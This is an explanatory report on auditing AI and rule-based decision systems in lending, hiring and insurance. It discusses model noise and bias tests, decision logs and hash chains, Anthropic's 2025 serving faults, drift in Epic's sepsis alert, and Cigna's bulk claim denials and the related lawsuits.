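Sol changed only 1.7% of its fit labels but almost a fifth of its shortlists. A candidate who scores 88 is in no danger of falling below 50, but may be one point away from sixth place. An employer who tested only the labels would conclude that Sol was very stable, and the usual statistic for agreement between runs, 0.987 out of 1, would support that conclusion. The noise test therefore has to use the same kind of decision as the real system. Han found near-perfect consistency in Claude Opus 5 on cases with a few fixed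 outcomes, which is weak evidence of how consistently the model would rank 50 people.

Laya gave the same scores every time, yet it ranked candidates barely better than chance. When the researchers added one line to the top of a CV, giving a name or stating gender, ethnicity or origin, between 12% and 24% of Laya's shortlisted candidates fell off the shortlist.

They added the same lines for the other models to look for bias. The lines had no statistically significant effect on either OpenAI model's scores, but they did on JEV's, where the largest effect was 0.37 of a point out of 100. This doesn't show that JEV is the most biased of the three, because Luna's scores vary about eight times as much as JEV's between identical runs, so an effect of that size could easily go unnoticed.

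With Sol, the added lines removed between 4% and 15% of shortlisted candidates, less than the 18% removed by rerunning it unchanged. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the reruns rescored everyone in the pool at once. The bias test rescored one candidate while the others kept their old scores, so the ranking had fewer ways to change.

Since customers can't lower the temperature on these models, averaging several runs is the main way left to reduce the noise. At the study's prices, seven scores for one CV cost about half a cent with Luna and seven cents with Sol. If the runs are independent, averaging seven would cut the standard deviation of Luna's scores from 4.1 points to about 1.6. The log should then hold all seven answers, because the average alone doesn't show whether a candidate scored 70 every time or ranged from 60 to 80.

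Decision models look like the better choice for a task like this. JEV was nearly as accurate as the OpenAI models, far more consistent and more than 20 times faster, though none of the three was very accurate. Since October 2026, OpenAI has also offered Luna through a new "Decisions" service, which returns fixed types of answer much faster. Ul Haq and colleagues used the ordinary service, so their figures for Luna may not apply to the new one.

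The paper also gives the OpenAI models' effort setting only as "default", a record that can easily go out of date. OpenAI's current guide lists medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, but if the company changed that, someone repeating the study with the same code would be testing the model at a different effort setting.

### A sample decision record

Suppose the bank now uses Claude Opus 5.5 and refuses an applicant on 24 November 2026. A useful record might look like this:

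| Field | Example entry | Reason for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, and model that answered | claude-opus-5-5 for both | The two can differ |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k | Not sent; not settable on this model | Separates the bank's choices from the supplier's |
| Effort | Not sent; medium by default | The default depends on the model |
| Tokens written | 2,310 | Indicates how much reasoning took place |
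| Prompt | Version 14, with its full text | Small edits can change decisions |
| Input | The form, payment record and letter, exactly as sent | A rerun needs the same file |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy, section 4, edition of 3 November | The policy may have changed since |
| Tool calls | Credit-agency search, with the exact query and result | A rerun may find different information |
| Output | The whole response, why it ended, and the decision taken from it | Programs can misread answers |
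| Supplier's reference | The request number | Lets the supplier trace the request |
| Time | 14:07:32 UTC | Matches the decision to changes at the supplier |
| Reviewer | Name, decision, documents seen, times of opening and approval | Identifies who was responsible |

The bank should copy the settings from the request its computers actually sent. Khatchadourian's false log entries came from recording what the program was meant to send. A blank entry is also inadequate because it could mean that the program sent no value, that the model doesn't allow the setting, or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

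The model that answers may not be the one the bank requested. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its recent models to block requests that seem to involve dangers such as hacking or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a customer can choose to have another Claude model answer a blocked request. The reply then includes the name of the model that produced it. For about an hour afterward, requests in that conversation may go straight to the second model.

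This is unlikely to affect a loan application, but it could matter in hiring. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity and biology work can trigger the classifiers. If an applicant's job is to test companies' defences by breaking into them, a different model might therefore score her CV, and her score would be compared with the other applicants' scores from the usual model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a manual page for its model-testing software Inspect, describes how the software handles this by recording which model produced each answer.

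If the customer has not set up a second model, a blocked request comes back as a normal response with no text in it and a note that the model declined. A badly written program might look for the word "yes", fail to find it and reject the applicant. The record would then show a rejection that no model had made, so it should include the reason the response ended as well as the decision.

"Prompt" in the table has to cover every instruction the model receives. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads while working, and strongly recommends checking them. A bank that numbered each version of its main prompt but let staff edit a shared guidance file without logging the edits would miss some of the most important changes.

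### Standard formats and protection against tampering

The bank could take some of its log fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps about its own operation. The versions of its generative AI conventions published in 2025 have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and fields for the sampling parameters, token counts and the reason a response ended.

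These conventions exist mainly to help engineers find faults. By default, they leave out the text of prompts and answers, which can be sensitive, and they have no field for a human reviewer. Engineers also commonly keep only a sample of such records and delete them after a few weeks. That is sensible for studying slow responses, but it does not help an applicant who complains in the spring about a refusal in November. The bank could use the standard field names, record the text, add its own fields for the reviewer and the effective settings, and keep every record.

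It would also need to show that nobody had edited the records after a complaint. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text, and any change to the text produces a different code. Before saving record 1,001, the program computes a hash from that record and the hash of record 1,000. If somebody later alters record 500, the hashes for that record and every record after it no longer match the saved ones.

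A person with full control of the system could recompute the whole chain. To detect this, the bank can send the latest hash to its auditor every hour, because a rewritten chain would not reproduce that hash. The auditor learns nothing about any applicant from the hash.

A variant arranges the hashes in a tree, with each one computed from the two below it. The bank can then prove to an applicant that her record belongs to a set of a million by disclosing about 20 hashes, without showing her anyone else's file.

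Neither design ensures that the records are true. Khatchadourian's false temperatures would have passed every check. A chain also can't reveal a decision that the program never logged. The bank can find such gaps by comparing the number of records with the number of decision letters it sent.

### Objections to keeping so much

Storage is the weakest objection. If a record with a long application, several policy documents and the full output comes to 100 kilobytes of text, a million decisions would take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Scanned documents are much larger, but the bank probably stores those already, and the record can refer to a fixed copy by its hash.

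Privacy is a more serious concern, because the record is one more place from which an applicant's income, debts and perhaps medical history could leak. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends hashing a user's name or email address before sending it as an identifier. This is worth doing, but it doesn't make the record anonymous, because a letter about a hospital stay can identify its writer without a name.

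A better answer is to divide the record. The configuration contains almost nothing personal, so the bank can keep it for years and let its analysts use it freely. The application, the output and the tool results belong in encrypted storage that few people can open, and the bank can delete them once the period for complaints and any legal duty to keep them have ended. The hash chain stays intact after the deletion if it contains only hashes. The program should mix a random number into each hash and delete that number with the file. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short file and check the guess against the hash. After deletion, the bank can still show which model and prompt it used, but it can no longer rerun the case. I think the bank should accept that loss.

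The bank cannot log settings that the supplier does not disclose, such as the size of the batch a request ran in. Some responses contain clues, though. OpenAI's older chat service provides a "system fingerprint" that customers can use to notice changes in the software behind a model. Its responses also show which class of service handled a request, which may differ from the one the customer asked for. OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting on that service and never promised that the setting would make answers repeatable. Even if the bank logs every clue it receives, it will miss some changes and have to rely on rerunning its audit set to detect them. The time in each record then shows which decisions were made between the last good run and the first bad one.

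Finally, the log may lack the model's reasoning, which many people would consider the most important part. Recent Claude models return none of it by default. The bank can get a summary, but only if it asks for one when it makes the request. If it demands the full reasoning in the answer, the classifiers can block the request, although Anthropic allows customers to ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

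*Escaping the Agreement Trap* found that a model's reasoning can change between runs while its decision stays the same, so even a complete transcript wouldn't reliably show what caused a decision. If an applicant asks whether two late payments led to her refusal, the bank can get better evidence by running her file 20 times as it was and 20 times without the late payments, then comparing how often the model refuses. It can do this only if it has kept the full input and the configuration, and only while the supplier still offers the model. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, so a bank that used it would have to finish any such tests before then.

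## Drift in Anthropic's 2025 service faults and the Epic sepsis alert

In August 2025, some of Anthropic's customers began to get worse answers from Claude, although they were using the same models and settings. A complete log of their requests would have shown nothing unusual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three faults in the software and machines that run the models.

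A hospital alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of patient-record software, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version drifted because the patients changed. Its formula had fixed weights, so the same patient data always produced the same score. A bank that reruns old loan files can detect a fault like Anthropic's but not a change in its applicants, because the old files stay the same.

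### Three faults behind unchanged model names

| Fault | Began | Main fix | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% for Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Senseless tokens became likely | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
| The most probable token could disappear | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

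Anthropic's system began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that were being prepared for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made this much more common, and the worst hour came on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because the system tended to keep a user on the same server, some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

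The second fault was a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The third fault was in the software that picks each token. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that this software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. The token could be dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. In late August, the company deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the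 next time. For the bank's applicant, whose "yes" has a probability of 62%, losing the top token would have left only "no" at any temperature.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Users had complained earlier, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores barely moved, and those scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, healthy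 server can't detect that customers' requests are going to the wrong server.

### An earlier change between versions of GPT-4

Suppliers also change the models themselves, sometimes with larger effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 at temperature 0.1. On one task, judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

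The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March but mostly stopped in June, when its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version called almost every number composite (not prime), so it got nearly all of the 500 composites right but recognised only about 12 of the 500 primes. It would have scored almost full marks on a test containing only composite numbers. The bank's audit set therefore needs both files that should be approved and files that should be refused.

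Chen and colleagues also measured how often the two versions answered the same question differently, which is in effect a flip rate. On a second task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, 77.2% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June. Its accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2% over the same period, so a high flip rate does not by itself mean that the new answers are worse.

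### A sepsis score with fixed weights

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scored every patient every 15 minutes. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The alert went off in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight people to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

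The accuracy of such a model is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The difference came mainly from definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict what doctors have already recognised. Michigan researchers later studied this problem again, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that they suspected some of the model's data reflected doctors' own concerns about a patient.

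The 2021 study showed that a perfectly repeatable system can be much less accurate in use than its supplier reported. It didn't measure drift, because it covered less than a year and compared the model with its supplier's figures. The model was similarly inaccurate at other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a combined AUC of 0.65 across three studies. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two emergency departments in Houston in 2023, where the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

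Accuracy also varied between hospitals that used the same formula. It was lower where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A bank that starts using a scoring model in a new region could have the same problem without changing its software.

### The change in patients in 2020

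The patients changed abruptly when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each hospital system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

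Part of this increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Cancellations alone could have raised the share of patients with alerts, but not the total number of alerts. The increase in that total must have come from new or sicker patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct, so their figures show that the model's output changed, but not whether its accuracy fell.

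The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in hospital was fairly good evidence of a bacterial infection, but many of the new patients had fevers caused by a virus. Rerunning the model on the hospital's 2019 patient records that April would have produced the same scores as before.

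The best measurements of accuracy falling over time come from researchers who built their own sepsis models. For *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, researchers trained models on public hospital records. One that used the same kinds of data as Epic's fell from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to random guessing. Because it was a neural network and Epic's model was a simpler formula, the result shows that a sepsis model can lose accuracy this way, but not that Epic's did.

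Performance declined less in another test. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

### The second version, and how to measure it

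Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and was better at every site. But when each hospital set the alert to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so one that suits one hospital may be wrong for another. Epic said 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the original.

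In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version without showing its scores to doctors and calculated its accuracy every week, as a careful buyer should. They found no drift between March and August 2024. This is encouraging, but the period was short and included nothing like the start of the pandemic.

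Their results also show that an organisation could easily mistake a change of method for drift. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the team used. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference with a copy of the model that had no local training. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked, hour after hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Doctors on the ward experience something closer to the second result. A bank should likewise write down what counts as a bad loan, and over what period, before it starts to track accuracy.

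### Building an audit set and a control limit

The bank can start with a fixed set of 500 past applications. The set should contain clear approvals, clear refusals and plenty of close cases, because decisions on close cases change first. Some applications should be for loans whose repayment record the bank knows.

Next, the bank runs the set ten times without changing anything, at different hours and on different days, and takes the most common decision on each file as the reference answer. It then runs the set another ten times and counts how many decisions in each run differ from the reference. The average is the baseline flip rate, or noise floor, which any real change has to exceed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same kind of repetition for researchers who use language models to label documents.

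Suppose the baseline is 4%, or 20 files out of 500. Individual runs will vary around this figure by chance, and the size of the variation depends on the number of files. With baseline p and n files, the usual control limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or about 0.0088, so the limit is 6.6%, which allows at most 33 changed decisions. If a run has a flip rate of 8%, or 40 changed decisions, the bank should investigate. With only 100 files, the limit would be almost 10%, and a flip rate of 8% would pass.

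An unchanged system will cross the 6.6% limit in about one run in 450, so if the bank runs the set daily, it will get a false alarm a little less than once a year. A limit of two standard errors would produce one about every month, and staff who investigate a false alarm every month may stop taking the alarms seriously. But the 6.6% limit often misses small changes in a single run. If the true flip rate rose to 6%, one run would cross the limit only about a quarter of the time, though seven daily runs would have almost a 90% chance of crossing it at least once.

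The formula assumes that every file is equally likely to flip and that files flip independently, but neither assumption is quite true. If all the flips came from 40 close files that each flipped half the time, chance variation would be smaller and the proper limit would be about 5.9%. The variation would be larger if a busy server tends to affect many files at once. The bank can check this by measuring how much its ten baseline runs differed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that control charts come from factories, where the data are much more uniform.

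At its initial rate, Anthropic's routing fault would have affected only about four of the 500 files. Even if all four decisions had changed, the expected total would have risen from 20 to 24, well within the limit. At the rate of the worst hour, the fault would have affected 80 files, and the bank would probably have noticed if more than a fifth of those decisions changed. A set that always ran at three in the morning might have missed that hour, so it makes sense to spread the files over the day. The set should also go through the same account, software and route as real applications.

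When a run exceeds the limit, the bank should repeat it immediately. If the second result is also above the limit, the change is probably not due to chance. Staff can then check the log for changes, see whether the flips go mostly from "yes" to "no" or the other way, and compare the new decisions with known repayments. Until they find the cause, a person should decide the close cases.

The bank has to compare each run with the same reference answers until it accepts a deliberate change. If it compared each week only with the week before, a slow drift could change a few more decisions every time and never cross the limit. The bank should rerun the set before it adopts a new prompt or model, and whenever a supplier changes a default such as the effort setting. Camuffo and colleagues found that wording and choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in their labelling tasks.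 Once the bank has accepted a change, it should record new reference answers and a new baseline, but keep the old ones for comparison.

### Tracking inputs, outputs and outcomes separately

The audit set tests the system on past applicants. To find out whether current applicants differ, the bank has to monitor incoming applications, the system's decisions and, later, repayments.

| What to track | When it is available | Anthropic's faults | The sepsis alert in 2020 |
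|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate on the audit set | Within hours | Rises if the fault reaches enough files | No change |
| Inputs | Same day | No change | More patients with viral fevers |
| Outputs | Same day | Odd text, perhaps a different approval rate | Alerts per patient more than double |
| Outcomes | Days for sepsis, months or years for loans | Worse if the fault lasts | Not measured by Wong and colleagues |

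Inputs can change for ordinary reasons. Finlayson and colleagues list many in medicine, including new laboratory tests, different diagnosis codes, mergers that bring in rural patients, and an update to the records software that quietly redefines a variable. A bank might face the same problem if a credit agency changes how it counts late payments.

Banks often summarise such shifts with the population stability index. They divide applicants into bins, for example ten income bands, and compare each band's share now with its share in a baseline period:

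PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

Here e_i is the expected share in bin i, taken from the baseline, and a_i is the actual share. A bin's term is zero if its share hasn't changed and positive if it has grown or shrunk, since both factors then have the same sign. Changes in different bins therefore can't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, a total under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a lot.

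That rule can be misleading, as the hospital figures show. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9.4% before COVID-19 to 20.5% afterwards, while the share who did not fell from 90.6% to 79.5%. The alert bin contributes 0.111 × ln(0.205/0.094), or 0.087, and the no-alert bin contributes 0.015. The total is about 0.10, which only just counts as a moderate change, although the alert rate had more than doubled and a hospital had switched the system off.

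The rule's main weakness is that it ignores sample size. With ten bins and 100 applicants in each period, chance produces an average index of about 0.18, so a small bank would get frequent false alarms. With the hospitals' two bins and thousands of patients, chance would produce an average below 0.001. A control limit based on the number of cases works better in both situations.

An empty bin also causes difficulty because it makes the logarithm undefined, so analysts usually merge it with a neighbouring bin. The index ignores the order of the bins, so a shift of applicants from the lowest income band to the highest can produce the same score as a shift to the next band up. It usually covers one variable at a time, so it can miss a new combination of familiar values. It also cannot detect a change in what a value means. In 2020 it might have shown that more patients had fevers, but not that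 fever had become weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis.

It also depends on choosing the right data. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) recommends the index for checking whether a language model's brand recommendations have drifted. Żatuchin had to correct the first version, partly because its drift test read a field that counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer.

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of accuracy, but they arrive late. A borrower may take two years to default, and the bank may approve thousands of similar loans in the meantime. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier result as a warning, such as survival after five days for a model that predicts survival after 30. The bank could track missed payments in the first three months. That would identify borrowers who were in trouble from the start, but not those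 who would struggle only after an interest-rate rise.

Decisions also affect the outcomes that the bank later uses to judge them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in hospitals. If doctors respond to a correct alert and prevent the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. In lending, the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the model starts refusing creditworthy people, the repayment rate among approved customers may even improve. The bank can get some evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off, though some of those loans will go bad.

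People who work with a system may notice trouble before these measures detect it. Michigan paused the sepsis alert after nurses complained, and customers' complaints led Anthropic to find its faults. Loan officers should have an easy way to report odd decisions. The bank should also count these reports each week so that it can recognize an increase, because Anthropic received complaints in early August but could not tell them from the normal level.

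### Pinned versions and their retirement

Many suppliers let customers pin a model, which means requesting one dated version that the supplier promises not to retrain. Pinning prevents sudden changes like the one in GPT-4 between March and June 2023. But suppliers can still change how they batch requests, compress the model or route traffic, as Żatuchin notes.

Pinning a model also does not address changes in applicants. The original sepsis model was effectively pinned for years, and the hospitals that kept it had a system that was stable but less accurate than its replacement.

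Eventually the supplier withdraws the pinned version and the bank has to switch to a newer one. While both are available, the bank should run the audit set several times on each, because some of the differences between them will be random. If each model's decisions change on 4% of files from one run to the next, but the two models' decisions differ on 9%, the upgrade has changed real decisions, and a loan officer should read the files where the decision consistently changed. The bank may have to switch before any loan approved under the old version has had time to default.

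### What US bank supervisors now ask

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American banks had followed since the Fed issued it in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main idea that a bank is responsible for the models it buys as well as those it builds. Even if a supplier refuses to reveal its code, data or methods, the bank should try to understand how the model works, validate it or have someone else do so, and monitor it after adoption. The guidance separates outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened, from ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

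This advice is sensible for the bank in our example, but it doesn't apply to the bank's loan-screening system. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. The regulators also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance therefore covers a large bank's traditional credit model but not a small bank's use of a language model for the same decisions.

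Even where it applies, the guidance is not binding, unlike the EU's monitoring duties for high-risk AI. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. The rules for language models may become clearer, as the regulators plan to issue a request for information on banks' AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

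## Doctors' sign-off on insurance denials at Cigna

Human sign-off is meant to catch consistent errors, which a log and an audit set can miss. Many American states require health insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before refusing to pay on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

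### Matching codes and signing in batches

The system behind the refusals, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), was a set of fixed rules. A bill from a doctor or laboratory carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses that justified each procedure. The software paid claims whose codes matched the list. It marked the rest for denial as "not medically necessary" and sent them to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims.

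Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed the denials in batches without ever seeing the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team designed the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

One of them came from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had a vitamin D test in 2021 for persistent bone pain. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overruled Cigna, and the company paid.

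RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objects that ProPublica's story never gave the diagnosis codes on the patient's bill. The software may have applied its list correctly to a badly coded claim. But a doctor who opened the file could have seen that the patient had bone pain and asked for a better code.

### The arithmetic of 1.2 seconds

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 reviews over two months took 100 hours, less than a third of the about 340 hours a doctor works in that time at 40 hours a week. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 74 doctors. The busiest medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

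The average probably flatters the process, since nobody who signs 50 denials at once looks at each for a second.

These figures come from internal Cigna spreadsheets that the reporters saw. Cigna didn't answer their detailed questions about the numbers and hasn't disputed them in its later public statements. In court, it denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains them, along with most other paragraphs. The figures are consistent with Cigna's report that it pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the system handled about five million claims in two months, which is plausible for a company whose plans cover 18 million people.

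### Cigna's reply

Cigna responded in *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments* (2023) and, at greater length, in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says PxDx exists to pay doctors faster. According to Cigna, the system covers about 50 cheap tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that are necessary only for certain diagnoses, and the company publishes its coverage policies. Cigna says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and that most patients owe nothing extra because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for a refused test.

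A doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically, or can appeal. Cigna adds that its medical directors do review mismatched claims and will discuss them with the patient's doctor. It says Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, denies similar claims without offering that discussion. ProPublica says Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna also says that savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

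Much of Cigna's reply is a good answer to the charge that patients went untreated, but it is less convincing about the purpose of the system. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating in an internal presentation that doing so would reject 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. The reply also does not explain how a medical director could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

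The right to appeal helps only people who use it, and Cigna expected about 5% to do so. ProPublica later reported that customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans paid for by Medicare, appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise treatment and won about 80% of those appeals. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, Cigna would reverse about 4% of PxDx denials, and nobody would learn whether the 95% that weren't appealed were correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is not the error rate for all denials. An insurer could estimate that rate by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 files would usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true rate.

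### Why the problem carries over to AI models

Cigna insists that PxDx involves no AI and no algorithm. Cigna's *Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025) again denies that it involves an algorithm, but admits that the company used PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary. Checking codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, though it certainly isn't a language model.

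But the sign-off failed because the doctors saw too little and spent too little time, and neither problem depends on how the software reached its recommendation. The same practice would be worse with a language model. Cigna could defend PxDx by saying that doctors had carefully approved the list once and didn't need to approve each match. A bank that uses a language model to assess applicants has no such list. The model might refuse one applicant because of her debts and another because of the tone of her letter, and only someone who read both files could tell. The model can also produce a fluent explanation, which a hurried reviewer may accept instead of reading the file.

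### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using the PxDx software. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that the promise could not mean an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the software. Because a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, he made no finding about what Cigna had done.

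Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. Three of the six patients, including the lead plaintiff, also lost their claims about the use of PxDx. Cigna gave evidence that it sends a distinctive letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to those three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Recording which system handled each claim can therefore protect the company as well as the customer.

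By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on 29 October to let them represent a wider class of customers. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar suit, Snyder v. Cigna, was under way in Connecticut.

The related case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts the care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer used "rigid and unrealistic predictions for recovery" to stop paying for elderly patients' care too early. The plaintiffs put the tool's error rate at 90%, but Today's General Counsel's *UnitedHealth Faces Lawsuit Over AI Use to Deny Medicare Claims* (2025) explains that this figure comes from appealed denials. It therefore has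 the same weakness as the appeal figures for Cigna.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a much more careful process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who each have eight to twelve weeks of training and review each patient's clinical information individually. According to the memorandum, nH Predict only helps people plan care.

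No court has yet decided which account is right. In February 2025, a judge dismissed five of the seven claims but kept the two based on contract, because the insurer's documents had promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company may withhold the source code and data. It must also produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and doctors who make recommendations about this care. Those records could show whether staff felt free to disagree with the tool.

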